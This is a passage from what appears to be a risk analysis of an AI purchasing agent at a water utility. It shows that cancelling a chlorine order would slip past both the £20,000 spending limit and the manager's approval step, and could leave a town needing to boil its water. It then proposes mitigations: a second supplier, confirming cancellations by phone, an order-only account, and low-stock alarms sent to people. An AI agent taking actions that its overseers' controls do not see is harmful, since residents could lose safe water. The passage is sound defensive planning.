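| The utility has to find and approve a new supplier | 21 days | 14 |

In the last case the utility might have to tell the whole town to boil its water. None of the money controls would have prevented this. The £20,000 limit applies to what the agent spends, and cancelling an order spends nothing, so the mistake would count as £0 in the calculation of financial exposure. The manager approves each new order, but the supplier may accept a cancellation without asking her.

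The utility could approve a second supplier now, which would remove the 14-day gap but would require some paperwork and perhaps a small regular order. It could also ask the first supplier to confirm any cancellation by telephone, or to give the agent an account that can place orders but not cancel them. The agent could still cause a shortage by failing to renew the standing order, so each station's low-stock alarm should go to a person who can order chlorine without the agent.
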